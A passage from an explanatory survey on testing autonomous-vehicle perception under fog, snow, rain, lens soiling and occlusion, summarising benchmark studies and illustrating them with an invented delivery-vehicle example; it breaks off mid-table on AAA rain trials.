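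Pettersen and Zhu propose using the coefficients as safety limits. For Faster R-CNN in fog, the average coefficient was 70%, and they infer that the detector is dangerous to rely on above that strength. But an average is a poor limit, because many images fail before it. The standard deviation between images was 18 points, so if the values roughly follow a bell curve, about one image in six had failed by a strength of 52%. A company that wants few failures needs to know the strength at which, say, 1% of images have failed, and 100 images are too few to estimate it well.

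With simulated snow, the confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply at the first step and then recovered as the snow got heavier. Pettersen and Zhu blame the software that draws the snow, since four different detectors are unlikely to share such a weakness. Testers should look at the altered images wherever a confidence curve changes unexpectedly.

They also tested detectors for a student racing team's driverless car, which has to recognise cones beside the track. Extra training that included simulated weather raised the average coefficient from 83.9% to 89.6%. But in snow, the original detector scored 72.4% and none of the retrained ones scored above 69.7%, even though their training had included snow.

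### From the image to the vehicle

System tests examine whether a vehicle would crash, which a worse detection score doesn't show. Software uses the altered image to steer the vehicle, and the vehicle's new position determines the next image. Small errors can cancel out over several frames or carry the vehicle off the road.

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, ran both component and system tests with altered images. They collected 38 types of alteration from earlier research and kept 32 that left the scene recognisable and drivable. In the component test, they measured how well a segmentation network labelled the pixels of computer-generated streets. In the system test, a second network steered and accelerated a car along ten tracks in each of two simulators, with each alteration applied at five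 strengths. The software had to alter each frame within 33 milliseconds to keep up with the simulation, which ruled out zoom blur because it took 96 milliseconds.

| Effect | Segmentation score (IoU) | Completed drives, Udacity simulator | Completed drives, Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |

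Snow hardly affected segmentation but ended most of the drives in one simulator, while scattered black and white pixels showed the opposite pattern. The segmentation network and the driving network are different models with different tasks, so these results don't show that component tests mispredict what a vehicle will do. Results also differed between the two simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this is probably because one models the grip of the wheels and the other moves the car more directly, though each simulator also had a separately trained copy of the driving network. A more reliable comparison for the delivery company would run one detector through both tests, with the vehicle's real braking and steering in the simulation.

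They also trained both networks further on altered images and then tested them in simulated weather. Segmentation in rain improved from 0.39 to 0.65, and the share of completed drives in fog rose from 14% to 57%. The share of completed drives also rose in clear weather, from 64% to 78%, so some of the benefit probably came from training on new roads. Training a third copy of each network for the same amount on unaltered images would have separated this effect from that of the alterations. The gains do not contradict the findings of Geirhos and colleagues, because the extra training already included versions of fog and snow.

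A test can also ask whether the detector reacts in time. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, had a simulated car approach a stop sign at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h). They calculate the stopping distance in metres as

s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. With a one-second reaction, the car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Five detectors examined each frame, and the car passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 before it was 25.55 metres from the sign.

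Vassilev and colleagues tested sign detectors under three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, with four degrees of obstruction. This gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios, to which they added 1,056 harsher ones. The detectors passed many scenarios comfortably. Dense fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather settings. When an ambulance partly hid the sign in clear weather, the detectors reached the required confidence only within 13.55 metres of it. With the same ambulance plus cloud, rain, fog and darkness, they reached it at 11 to 12 metres. The ambulance accounted for most of the delay in these two cases.

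The rain results are too favourable because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 metres in every scenario. A car that recognised the sign at 30 metres in heavy rain would pass, although it might need 51 metres to stop on wet asphalt. The researchers acknowledge that the simulator's weather is simplified and that its images lack the motion blur of a real camera. Two runs with a real car also showed late or unstable detection, but a person was blocking the sign, so the results can't be used to judge how realistic the simulated fog and rain were.

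The delivery vehicle needs 7.8 metres to stop from 15 km/h on a wet road. By the same formula, fog with a visibility of 50 metres leaves 54% of the contrast at 7.8 metres and 10% at 30 metres. A detector that misses most people at 30 metres in such fog might still be safe if it reliably finds them while they are still well over 8 metres away.

### Reading a robustness curve

The company now tests two detectors on the same pedestrians in rendered fog, fixing each detector's confidence threshold in advance. The table shows the invented results and the contrast that remains at 20 metres.

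| Visibility | Contrast at 20 m | Miss rate, detector A | Miss rate, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 10% | 6% |
| 400 m | 82% | 11% | 6% |
| 200 m | 68% | 13% | 7% |
| 100 m | 46% | 17% | 12% |
| 50 m | 21% | 24% | 40% |

Detector B has a lower average miss rate than A (14.2% against 15%) and does better in four of the five rows, but its miss rate rises sharply in the other. If the company tolerates at most 25% misses, A passes in every row, while B fails somewhere between 100 and 50 metres. Further tests at 90, 80, 70 and 60 metres would show where. The company could then install B and stop the vehicle when visibility drops to that point, but only if the vehicle can measure visibility reliably.

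The choice of horizontal axis affects how steep a curve looks. Each step down from 400 metres halves the visibility, which doubles the density of the fog, and the last step removes more contrast at 20 metres than any other. B's performance would seem to fall a little less suddenly if it were plotted against contrast. The company should also plot false alarms, since a detector could keep its miss rate low in fog by reporting people everywhere, even where there are none.

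In many published curves, the severity axis has no physical meaning. Lambertenghi and colleagues strengthened each effect until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. Wang and colleagues also describe their levels as subjective. Comparing two detectors at level 3 of the same fog is still fair. But a detector may appear to perform better in fog than in snow only because the researchers made the snow stronger.

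Pettersen and Zhu call for calibrating simulated fog against visibility in metres and simulated rain against rainfall in millimetres per hour. To check the fog, the delivery company could photograph a black-and-white board 20 metres from the camera on a day when its sensor measures a visibility of 100 metres. The board should have about 46% of its clear-day contrast, and it should have the same contrast when the software adds equally dense fog to a clear photograph of it.

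### Averages and combinations

A mean over all corruptions gives each the same weight, even those the vehicle rarely encounters. In ImageNet-C, the three kinds of noise together count three times as much as fog. The mean, like the overall miss rate, can therefore improve while the detector gets much worse in fog.

Even an average over many corruptions can show differences between models that don't appear on clean images. Wang and colleagues tested five sizes of the YOLOv8 detector on images of ships. The smallest and the largest both scored 99.3% on clean images at the usual IoU requirement of 0.5. On average over 25 corruptions, the smallest kept 79% of that score and the largest kept 85%. The largest model ran about a third as fast, so a company with a small onboard computer would have to weigh the extra robustness against slower reactions.

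Most benchmarks apply one effect at a time. Wang and colleagues also tested pairs, such as rain with fog, and found that the loss from a pair was neither the sum nor the product of the separate losses. Changing the contrast reduced the smallest detector's score by 43%, and adding raindrops on the lens increased the loss to 59.5%. At medium severity, raindrops alone did little harm, but combined with the contrast change they caused a much larger loss than either effect alone. A tester who had seen only the separate results might have left raindrops out of further tests.

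Combined effects are more likely to look unrealistic. If software darkens a street and then draws daytime rain over it, the streaks are far too bright for the scene. If it draws the rain first and then darkens everything, it leaves out the drops that shine in the headlights. To simulate a wet night, the software has to model where the light comes from, and testers still need some recordings from real wet nights to compare with the result.

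## Lens dirt, water drops and occlusion

In wet weather, drops settle on the camera's lens cover, and the front wheels throw up mud that dries there. In *Let's Get Dirty*, Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019) explain that such soiling differs from bad weather because it stays in place or moves slowly, while rain and snow change from frame to frame. Thick mud can also block the view completely, but a cleaning system can remove soiling.

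### How dirt changes the picture

A camera focused on a street several metres away can't also focus on a speck on its own lens. Light from each point in the street enters through the whole opening of the lens, so a small speck blocks only part of it. If the opening is 2 mm wide and the speck is 0.5 mm wide, the speck blocks about 6% of the light and leaves a faint shadow without clear edges. Mud that is wider than the opening can block all the light from some directions.

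Dirt also scatters light from elsewhere into the camera. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, combine the two effects in a model that amounts to

I′ = (1 − o) × I + o × D

where I is the brightness of a pixel in the clean image, o the opacity of the dirt at that pixel and D the brightness of the dirt, both after blurring. (Their own symbol α stands for the share of light that gets through, which is the reverse of opacity.)

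If dirt on the lens has a brightness of 90 and an opacity of 60%, and it covers the dark coat (40) and the wall (120) from the fog example, the coat becomes 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 90 = 70 and the wall becomes 102. The difference between them shrinks from 80 to 32. Dirt removes 60% of the contrast at any distance, whereas fog would hide a pedestrian at 100 metres but leave one at 5 metres visible.

This formula blurs only the dirt, so the pedestrian's outline loses contrast but stays sharp as long as some light gets through. Software that blurs the street behind a mask therefore imitates condensation better than dust.

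Gu and colleagues also measured the dirt on a real lens by projecting a checkerboard onto a scene and shifting it between photographs, so that each point was white in some and black in others. Any light recorded at a black point must have been scattered by the dirt. If a pixel's value is 134 on white and 54 on black, and a clean lens would give 200 and 0, then (134 − 54)/200 = 40% of the light gets through and the opacity is 60%. The delivery company could do much the same with a printed board before and after each round.

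### Water drops

Water needs a different model because a drop redirects light as well as blocking it. *Waterdrop Stereo* (You, Tan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a drop on glass acts like a tiny fisheye lens, showing a small, warped image of its surroundings. Near the rim, light meets the drop's inner surface at more than about 49 degrees from the perpendicular and reflects back into the water, which leaves a dark band. Drops that hold more water have wider bands.

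You et al. focused their camera on the drops, but a vehicle's camera focuses on the street, so the small picture in each drop blurs. *I Can See Clearly Now* (2019) describes drops as secondary lenses with varying degrees of blurring. A drop can send light from a street lamp to the pixels where a pedestrian should appear. The formula for dirt can't reproduce this at any opacity, because for each pixel it uses only the scene light that would reach that pixel through a clean lens.

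### Errors that repeat

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames, and the misses are independent. The chance of missing her ten times in a row is about one in ten million, so software that combines several frames will almost certainly find her. A smear on the lens removes this protection because it covers the same part of the image in every frame.

The smear can keep hiding the pedestrian as she walks, because if she and the vehicle are heading for the same point at steady speeds, her direction from the vehicle doesn't change. If the vehicle is travelling at 15 km/h and she is crossing from the left at 5 km/h, she stays about 18 degrees to the left until they collide. When the vehicle is 7.8 metres from the meeting point, its stopping distance on a wet road, she is about 12 degrees tall in the image, so a smear 15 degrees across in that direction could still hide all of her.

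### When one object hides another

A parked van can hide a pedestrian as completely as dirt on the lens can, but the van is part of the scene. Its edge is sharp, the area it hides changes as the camera moves, and cleaning the lens doesn't help. A test should score this kind of occlusion separately from lens blockage because the vehicle needs to respond differently.

To grade scene occlusion, the KITTI street-scene dataset labels pedestrians as fully visible, partly occluded or largely occluded, while other datasets give a visibility ratio from 0 to 1. *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (2025) uses this ratio to predict how likely a detector is to find someone, but notes that the labels measure how much of the bounding box is visible, not how much of the body. An object that covers only an empty corner of the box lowers the ratio without hiding any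 of the person.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) also distinguishes people behind objects from people behind other people, and puts those behind both in a third group. The distinction matters for safety because a vehicle that brakes for the first person in a group usually protects the others too, while a child behind a van may have nobody in front of her for the vehicle to brake for.

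*Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) reports that a YOLOv8 detector tested on KITTI missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. Occlusion may not explain the whole gap, because the occluded pedestrians were also farther away on average (16.9 metres against 13.2).

Their main aim was to recognise when a detected pedestrian is occluded. They estimate the pedestrian's distance from the height of the bounding box, then use a depth-estimation network to find the distance to the nearest surface inside the box. In one image, the box height gave 20.8 metres and the network gave 13.6, because the nearest surface belonged to an object in front of the pedestrian. Given one heavily occluded pedestrian and one fully visible one, the method correctly identified the occluded one 91% of the time. It did about as well among pedestrians at similar distances,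 so it isn't simply detecting that people are far away. A vehicle could use this signal to slow down.

It gives no warning when the van hides someone completely. To test that case, the company could have a dummy step out from behind a van and record how much of the dummy is visible in each frame and how far away the vehicle is when it first detects the dummy. In a simulator, testers can measure the visible share exactly by rendering the scene again without the van, as Onyenweaku and colleagues did.

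### Recordings through dirty lenses

Dirt on the lens is harder to study because recordings seldom contain much of it. The best-known real examples come from the car parts supplier Valeo. *WoodScape* (2019), the paper on its public driving dataset, explains that a car's front camera sits behind the windscreen, while the fisheye cameras around the body are exposed to dirt from the road. To collect examples, Valeo's engineers put dirt on the lenses by hand, drove for a while, and repeated this with new patterns.

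Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) published the first large study of these recordings, *SoilingNet*. They took every tenth frame from short videos, 76,448 images in total, and had people outline the soiled areas. An area counted as opaque if nothing behind it was visible, and as transparent if the colours of the scene still showed through. Their network checked each image in tiles of 64 by 64 pixels. It found about 99% or more of the soiled tiles on each of the four cameras, but 41% of the tiles it flagged on the front camera were clean. It often mistook motion blur for transparent dirt. In a separate test on whole images, a network trained only on the front and rear cameras did worse when the test included the side cameras.

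Valeo later published 5,000 soiling images as part of WoodScape, with 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, found that the images come in sequences of seven or eight frames from the same scene and camera, and that the official split puts frames from the same sequence in both the training and test sets. A network could therefore be tested on the same smear it was trained on. They made a new split that keeps sequences together, with 4,503 training images and 497 test images. They did not run the same network on both splits, so their results don't show how much the leak had raised earlier scores.

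Beránek and colleagues also checked the labels. In 685 images the labels were plainly wrong, for instance because the outline was cut off. Another 519 had ambiguous labels, and about 1,375 had inconsistent ones, with the same scene labelled "transparent" in one image and "semi-transparent" in another. If these groups don't overlap, more than half the dataset has a labelling problem. They propose clearer definitions. Lines seen through transparent dirt keep their shape. Semi-transparent dirt distorts lines but leaves objects recognisable, and opaque dirt hides everything behind it.

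One expert then removed bad examples from the training data in three increasingly strict steps. Networks trained on the first two cleaned sets did about as well as those trained on all the data, and took less time to train. Most networks trained on the strictest and smallest set did much worse. But all the networks were tested on the same images, whose labels had not been cleaned this way, so a network that had learned the better definitions could lose points when its output differed from a bad label.

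WoodScape also can't show how often lenses get dirty. Opaque dirt covers about 30% of the labelled pixels, far more than in ordinary driving.

### The missing clean twin

Uřičář and colleagues point out in *Let's Get Dirty* that hand-soiled recordings also lack a clean version of each dirty image, so a tester can't measure how much harm the dirt did.

To get matching dirty and clean images of a still scene, Li and Cao (2025), in *Seeing through Unclear Glass*, used two identical panes of glass. They put a dirty pane 3 to 12 centimetres in front of a camera on a tripod, took a picture, and repeated it with the clean pane. Glass shifts the light slightly, so using a pane both times keeps the images aligned. On a moving vehicle, a clean camera could sit beside the dirty one. *I Can See Clearly Now* describes a pair like this, with water dripped onto one lens. *SoilingNet* objects that slow dripping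 does not reproduce raindrops, which hit the lens hard and splash.

The other solution is to add the dirt with software. In *Let's Get Dirty*, one network learns to turn clean images into soiled ones, a second finds the dirty areas, and the software blends only those areas into the original image. A segmentation model trained on clean images scored a mean IoU of 56.6% on clean test images and 34.8% on the same images with added dirt. A model trained on soiled images scored 52.1% on the clean test images and 48.2% on the dirty ones.

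The second model's 48.2% may partly reflect guessing. The researchers used labels from the clean photographs even for areas behind the dirt, so a model could score by guessing what lay behind opaque mud. In the same experiment on Cityscapes, the model trained on soiled images did better on soiled images (38.0%) than on clean ones (35.5%). A model can often guess hidden pavement correctly because pavement is always there, but that does little to help the delivery vehicle detect a hidden pedestrian. The company should report results separately for pedestrians completely hidden by dirt.

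The researchers also trained networks to find dirt and tested them on 2,000 real soiled images. Training on artificial dirt alone gave a score of 47%, real dirt alone 74%, and both together 92%. Artificial dirt helped when added to real dirt but worked poorly on its own, even though people without expertise could not tell the two apart.

### Four kinds of artificial dirt

A newer collection, Occluded nuScenes, adds dirt to nuScenes, a set of drives through Boston and Singapore recorded with six cameras. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, describe four effects:

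- dirt: randomly placed patches, stronger where the image is bright
- water blur: a streaky blur of the whole image with drop shapes laid over it
- scratches: photographs of scratch marks laid over the image
- soiling patterns: areas taken from WoodScape's labels, in which the software blurs the street

The water blur does not bend light from the scene as a real drop would. The dirt formula adds patches to the image without first dimming the light from the street, so it also departs from the physical model.

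Dirt and water blur each have three severity levels, set by opacities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The researchers compared clean and altered images using structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images. Dirt lowered the score by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88 at the three levels, and water blur lowered it by 0.28, 0.29 and 0.45. The lightest dirt therefore changed the image about as much as the heaviest water blur. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports similar mismatches between nominal severity and actual distortion for noise, compression and colour shifts.

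Three driving models, each tested on a different task, lost 14 to 28% of their scores on the altered data. Vehicle segmentation fell from 47.4 to 34.3, map segmentation from 70.9 to 60.1 and object detection from 56.6 to 48.6. The losses aren't broken down by type of dirt, so they don't show whether mud is worse than scratches.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) applied only the WoodScape patterns. Mean average precision fell from 35.6% to 20.9% when the detector used cameras alone, and from 68.5% to 65.7% when it also had a laser scanner. In Occluded nuScenes, the same kind of pattern lowered structural similarity by 0.07 on average, less than any other effect. A change that barely affects structural similarity can evidently still do a detector a lot of harm, so testers should measure the drop in detection performance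 directly.

### Dirt and positioning

A dirty lens can also affect a vehicle's estimate of where it is. SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) software works out a camera's path from its images while building a map. Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026), in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, tested several SLAM systems with simulated weather and dirt. They simulated dirt as dark, soft-edged spots that stay in the same place in every frame, and set its severity by the number of spots (15, 40, 80 or 150).

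The table shows how much the position error grew at the highest severity, in 200 frames of a KITTI drive. The rain falls at an extreme 200 millimetres per hour.

| System | Error, clean images | Rain | Soiling | Rain and soiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM3 | 0.13 m | +31% | +1% | +45% |
| S3PO-GS | 1.10 m | +23% | +33% | +243% |
| GigaSLAM | 0.27 m | +189% | +2% | +283% |

For all three systems, the combination raised error by more than the two separate increases added together. The effect was less consistent at lower severities. With moderate rain and 40 spots, GigaSLAM's error was slightly lower than on clean images. The figures are averages of three runs on one short drive, so small differences mean little.

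Soiling alone barely affected two of the systems, but this is weak evidence that a pedestrian detector would tolerate it. Positioning software can use points from all over the image and do without some of them, while a pedestrian occupies one part of the image, which dirt may cover. The effect on positioning also depends on the setting. In an indoor recording, 150 spots raised ORB-SLAM3's error from 1 to 6 centimetres.

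Hefny and colleagues also built a search for the severity at which a system fails. It tests both ends of a range, then the middle, and keeps halving the interval that contains the change from pass to fail. They used it for fog at night and for dropped frames. The search would be less reliable for dirt, because it relies on results always getting worse as severity increases. On the KITTI drive, ORB-SLAM3's error was higher with 15 spots than with 150, perhaps because the position of the spots matters more than their number.

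### Does the vehicle notice?

A vehicle that knows its lens is dirty can clean it, slow down or stop. A test should therefore cover what happens after the mud arrives, a stage that also concerns US regulators in their inquiry into Tesla's detection of degraded cameras. For each trial, the company should record the opacity, area and position of the dirt, how long it stays, whether and when the vehicle notices, and what it does next. Here are four invented trials with smears that each cover 10% of the image:

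| Opacity | Position | Miss rate | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Over the rooftops | 10% | After 30 s | Sprays, lens clean |
| 90% | Over the left kerb | 32% | After 30 s | Sprays, lens clean |
| 40% | Over the left kerb | 19% | None | Drives on |
| 90% | Over the left kerb | 32% | After 30 s | Tank empty, drives on |

The pedestrian detector misses 10% of pedestrians with a clean lens, and the smear over the rooftops does not raise that rate. The thin smear over the kerb raises it less than the thick one does, but is more dangerous in practice because the thick one triggers a warning. If the vehicle meets 40 pedestrians an hour and nobody cleans the lens for three hours, the thin smear causes about 11 extra misses, while the thick one causes fewer than 0.1 before the warning. In the last trial, the blockage detector worked, but the vehicle did not respond to its output.

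Each smear, like each town, counts as only one observation, so the company needs many different ones.

Warnings can take longer than 30 seconds. According to Land Rover's instructions for a blind-spot radar, the blockage check runs only above 10 km/h and takes at least two minutes. If the delivery vehicle's camera check had a similar delay, the vehicle would travel 500 metres at full speed before detecting the mud.

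A more sensitive check wastes more cleaning water on false alarms. In one comparison, the best version of SoilingNet found 58% of soiling and raised false alarms 14% of the time. At that false-alarm rate, a vehicle that checked one image a minute and sprayed at every alarm would spray a clean lens 84 times in ten hours. Requiring several images in a row to agree would reduce unnecessary spraying but delay the response to real mud.

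The cleaning system needs testing too. ISO 24650 (ISO, 2024) is a standard procedure for this and covers dust, mud, frost, snow, mist and rain. It assesses only how clean the sensor's front surface is, not the data the sensor produces. A lens could be free of mud and still carry drops that bend the light, which is why some systems follow the spray with a blast of air. Detergent can also leave foam. The company should therefore measure the miss rate before, during and after cleaning, and repeat the trial with dried mud, a frozen nozzle and an empty tank.

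Car safety ratings are beginning to include such conditions. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, has added "robustness layers" to its 2026 protocol for crash avoidance. According to *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, one layer covers whether a function remains available in rain, fog, dirt, ice or humidity. Availability alone would be the wrong target for the delivery vehicle, because the vehicle should stop if a scratch or dried mud still hides the kerb after cleaning.

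## Recordings and trials in real bad weather

Real rain wets the lens and the road, starts the wipers and changes how people behave. Researchers test these effects together by recording ordinary drives in bad weather or staging trials with artificial rain and fog.

### The same street on a clear day

*ACDC* (2021) introduced 4,006 images of Swiss roads, split equally between fog, night, rain and snow. The researchers used GPS positions to match each one with a photograph of the same place in normal conditions. Each pair shows the same buildings and kerbs, but different cars and people.

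The annotators first labelled what they could recognise in the bad image, then used the clear one to label the rest, such as a stretch of road too dark to see. The dataset marks these unclear areas separately. Annotation took 3.3 hours per image.

HRNet, one of the best segmentation networks of the time, had a mean IoU of 80.4% on the clear-weather Cityscapes images. The table shows its scores on ACDC.

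| Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 38.4% | 20.6% | 44.8% | 35.1% | 35.3% |
| ACDC | 74.7% | 65.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 75.0% |

RefineNet, an older network, scored 43.7% when trained only on Cityscapes, which was better than HRNet with the same training, and 65.3% when trained on ACDC, which was worse. HRNet trained on both collections scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so adding bad-weather images to its training did not make it worse in good weather.

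The drop from 80.4% to 35.3% isn't all due to weather, because the country and the camera changed too. To separate the effect of weather from these other changes, an evaluator can run the Cityscapes network on the 1,503 labelled clear photographs and measure how much its score drops in Switzerland in good weather.

Night was the hardest condition overall, but people were hardest to identify in fog. The researchers trained a separate copy of another network on each condition, and the copies scored 53.5% for persons in fog, 67.4% at night, 70.8% in rain and 78.2% in snow. The researchers suggest that fog does most harm to small, distant figures, which have few pixels and lose most of their contrast. Pavements were hardest to identify in snow, which makes them look like the road.

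Scores have risen a good deal since 2021, when most of eight methods for adapting a Cityscapes network with unlabelled ACDC images did no better than the unadapted network. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, reached 75.7% that way, slightly more than HRNet had achieved with labels. They still describe snowy pavements as hard to tell from the ground beside them, and wet pavements as easy to confuse with the road. Without adaptation, the loss is still large. A network in *FRIEREN* (2025) fell from 81.9% on Cityscapes to 61.9% on ACDC. Night is still the hardest condition for *LiDSeg* (2026), a method for smaller networks, which scored 75.1% after training with ACDC's labels.

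### Ten thousand kilometres of winter

Vehicles often carry other sensors besides cameras, and weather affects them differently. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December. Their car carried ordinary cameras, a thermal camera, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It also had a gated camera, which emits a flash of infrared light and opens its shutter only when the light returns from a chosen distance. This excludes much of the light that nearby fog scatters back.

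People labelled every hundredth frame. They judged the weather by eye, calling fog light when visibility was below 1 km and dense when it was below 100 metres. They labelled about 5,500 frames in clear weather, 1,000 in light fog, 1,000 in dense fog and 4,000 in snow or rain.

The researchers trained detectors only on clear frames and tested them on recordings from other places. These are the average precision scores for cars of moderate difficulty:

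| Sensors | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Lidar | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| All four types, combined in a fixed way | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| All four types, combined adaptively | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

(The four types are the ordinary camera, the gated camera, lidar and radar.)

The lidar detector lost more than half its score in dense fog because the droplets reflect the laser pulses. The fixed combination did worse there than the camera alone because it had learned to rely on lidar in clear weather. The adaptive version gives less weight to a sensor whose data contain little detail. A test that fogged only the camera images would have missed this failure and might even have made lidar look like the remedy.

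The camera itself scored slightly higher in dense fog than in clear weather, although fog cannot have made the cars easier to see. Bijelic and colleagues explain that the foggy scenes had less traffic and longer gaps between vehicles, so fewer cars were hidden behind others. The labels may also have raised the score if annotators left out distant cars they could not see.

Later work on the same recordings locates objects in three dimensions, so its scores are not comparable with these. *SAMFusion* (Palladin, Dietze and colleagues, 2025) combined the same four types of sensor and scored 17.2 points higher than the next best method for pedestrians 50 to 80 metres away in dense fog.

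### Fog that seems to help

The dataset in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian, 2026) controls the location more closely but still has the same problem. One car with five cameras drove four routes, each in fog, rain, snow, direct sun, low light and darkness. It also drove the campus route in good light, for a total of 25 combinations of route and condition. People then drew boxes around the objects in 30 images from each combination.

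The table gives mAP@50:95 for YOLOv8 and two larger models, Co-DETR and SAM3.

| Route | Condition | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | Good light | 41.7 | 60.5 | 49.6 |
| Campus | Fog | 36.7 | 68.7 | 68.9 |
| Highway | Direct sun | 34.9 | 54.6 | 50.1 |
| Highway | Fog | 16.8 | 42.8 | 55.7 |
| Residential | Direct sun | 27.0 | 62.4 | 60.4 |
| Residential | Fog | 26.4 | 42.4 | 45.4 |
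| Rural | Direct sun | 48.8 | 76.4 | 72.4 |
| Rural | Fog | 53.1 | 78.1 | 73.1 |

In six of these twelve comparisons, the model scored higher in fog. Direct sun is itself difficult, which explains some of this, but SAM3 also gained 19 points in fog on the campus route, where the comparison was with good light. Each row is based on 30 images with about 127 labelled objects on average, in up to eight classes, so a few unusual cars or cyclists can change a score considerably. All three models scored lowest on the highway in darkness, where speed also blurred the images. SAM3 had the highest average across the weather and lighting conditions, at 56.1.

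The researchers then had SAM3 label the rest of their images and trained YOLOv8 on those labels, which raised YOLOv8's average from 34.2 to 50.2. They kept the 750 test images out of training, but the training images came from the same drives at half-second intervals. YOLOv8 had therefore probably been trained on many of the test scenes, and its gain on a new route could be much smaller.

Differences between scenes can hide the effect of fog. Suppose the delivery vehicle's detector misses 5% of nearby pedestrians and 30% of distant ones in clear weather, and 8% and 60% in fog. If half the labelled pedestrians are distant on clear days but only a tenth are in fog, the overall miss rate is 17.5% in clear weather and 13.2% in fog, even though the detector is worse at both distances in fog. Applying the clear-day mix of distances to the fog results gives a miss rate of 34%, which is the fairer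 figure to compare with 17.5%.

### Labelling what nobody can see

Gohari and colleagues told annotators to draw a box around every identifiable object larger than 20 by 20 pixels, and excluded smaller objects from the scoring. The test therefore leaves out pedestrians completely hidden by fog, because annotators can't identify them.

ACDC's clear-weather photographs solve this problem for fixed objects such as kerbs and buildings, but they can't show where a pedestrian was standing in the fog.

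Researchers can also use the marks for unclear areas to test whether a network's confidence is lower there. ACDC includes a score that rewards low confidence in those areas. One network scored 70.0% when the researchers treated it as fully confident everywhere, but only 67.8% with its own confidence values. Confidence values that matched the unclear areas perfectly would have raised the score to 73.3%.

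Weather labels can mislead too. The drives in K-Radar, a public collection of camera, lidar and radar data, were originally grouped by weather type for testing. *RAF* (2026) points out that "fog" or "heavy snow" does not show how badly the camera was affected, and sorts the 58 drives by the state of the image instead. The view is clear in 21 drives and partly blocked in 28. In the other nine, snow, rain or fog covers the whole image and no objects are visible. A vehicle that relies on its camera should stop in those nine, but a detection score doesn't measure whether it does.

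*FogDrive* (2026) notes that the fog images in ACDC also lack visibility measurements. Without these, an evaluator can't place the images on a robustness curve or tell whether they include fog with 50-metre visibility, in which the delivery vehicle must still work.

Recordings may well contain no thick fog, because it is rare. Bijelic and colleagues cite estimates that thick fog occurs during 0.01% of typical driving in North America, and that even foggy regions have visibility below 50 metres at most 15 times a year. At 0.01%, a delivery vehicle driven 14 hours every day would meet about half an hour of thick fog a year. Drivers also tend to stay at home in the worst weather, and a research team may do the same. Large general collections are little help. *ACDC* reports that only 1,346 of 10,000 labelled images from BDD100K showed fog, night, rain or snow.

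### Making fog indoors

In a fog chamber, testers can keep the scene the same and change only the fog. Bijelic and colleagues recorded 35,000 frames in one, under day and night lighting, at visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 metres. The camera images lost detail as the fog thickened, although the same kind of camera had seemed unaffected on the road. When visibility was below 50 metres, the lidar's range was at most about 25 metres, but the fog hardly affected radar.

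Some of the lidar's loss may come from its software. *Fog-FWL* (2026) found that the usual way of picking out peaks in the returning light discards most of the signals from objects in dense fog. Its recordings keep the whole returning signal so researchers can try to recover those objects, but the recordings do not yet include natural fog.

Artificial fog thins as the droplets settle or drift away, so testers have to measure it during every run. They can shine a beam of light across the chamber and measure the share that gets through. By the fog formula used for altered images, 46% of the light gets through 10 metres of fog when visibility is 50 metres. If the share rises to 57% during a run, visibility has improved to 70 metres, and the contrast of a pedestrian 30 metres away has nearly doubled, from 10% to 19%. A tester who measured only at the start would wrongly record the detector's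 result as one for 50-metre visibility.

Chambers are short, and their droplets can differ in size from natural ones. A test track, such as AstaZero in Sweden, has room to drive a complete vehicle towards a dummy and check whether it stops. The tester knows exactly where the dummy is, so the labels don't depend on what anyone can see. But a dummy in an empty lane is easier to detect than a pedestrian among parked cars, and wind can change the fog or rain from one run to the next.

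### Rain on the windscreen

In October 2021, the American Automobile Association (AAA) reported closed-course trials of automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance in production cars under simulated moderate to heavy rain. The cars approached a stationary vehicle in their lane. Michigan Business Network's *Rained Out* (2021) reprints the announcement.

| Trial in simulated rain | Result |
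|---|---|
| Emergency braking at 25 mph (40 km/h) | Collision in 17% of runs |
| Emergency braking at 35 mph (56 km/h) | Collision in 33% of runs |
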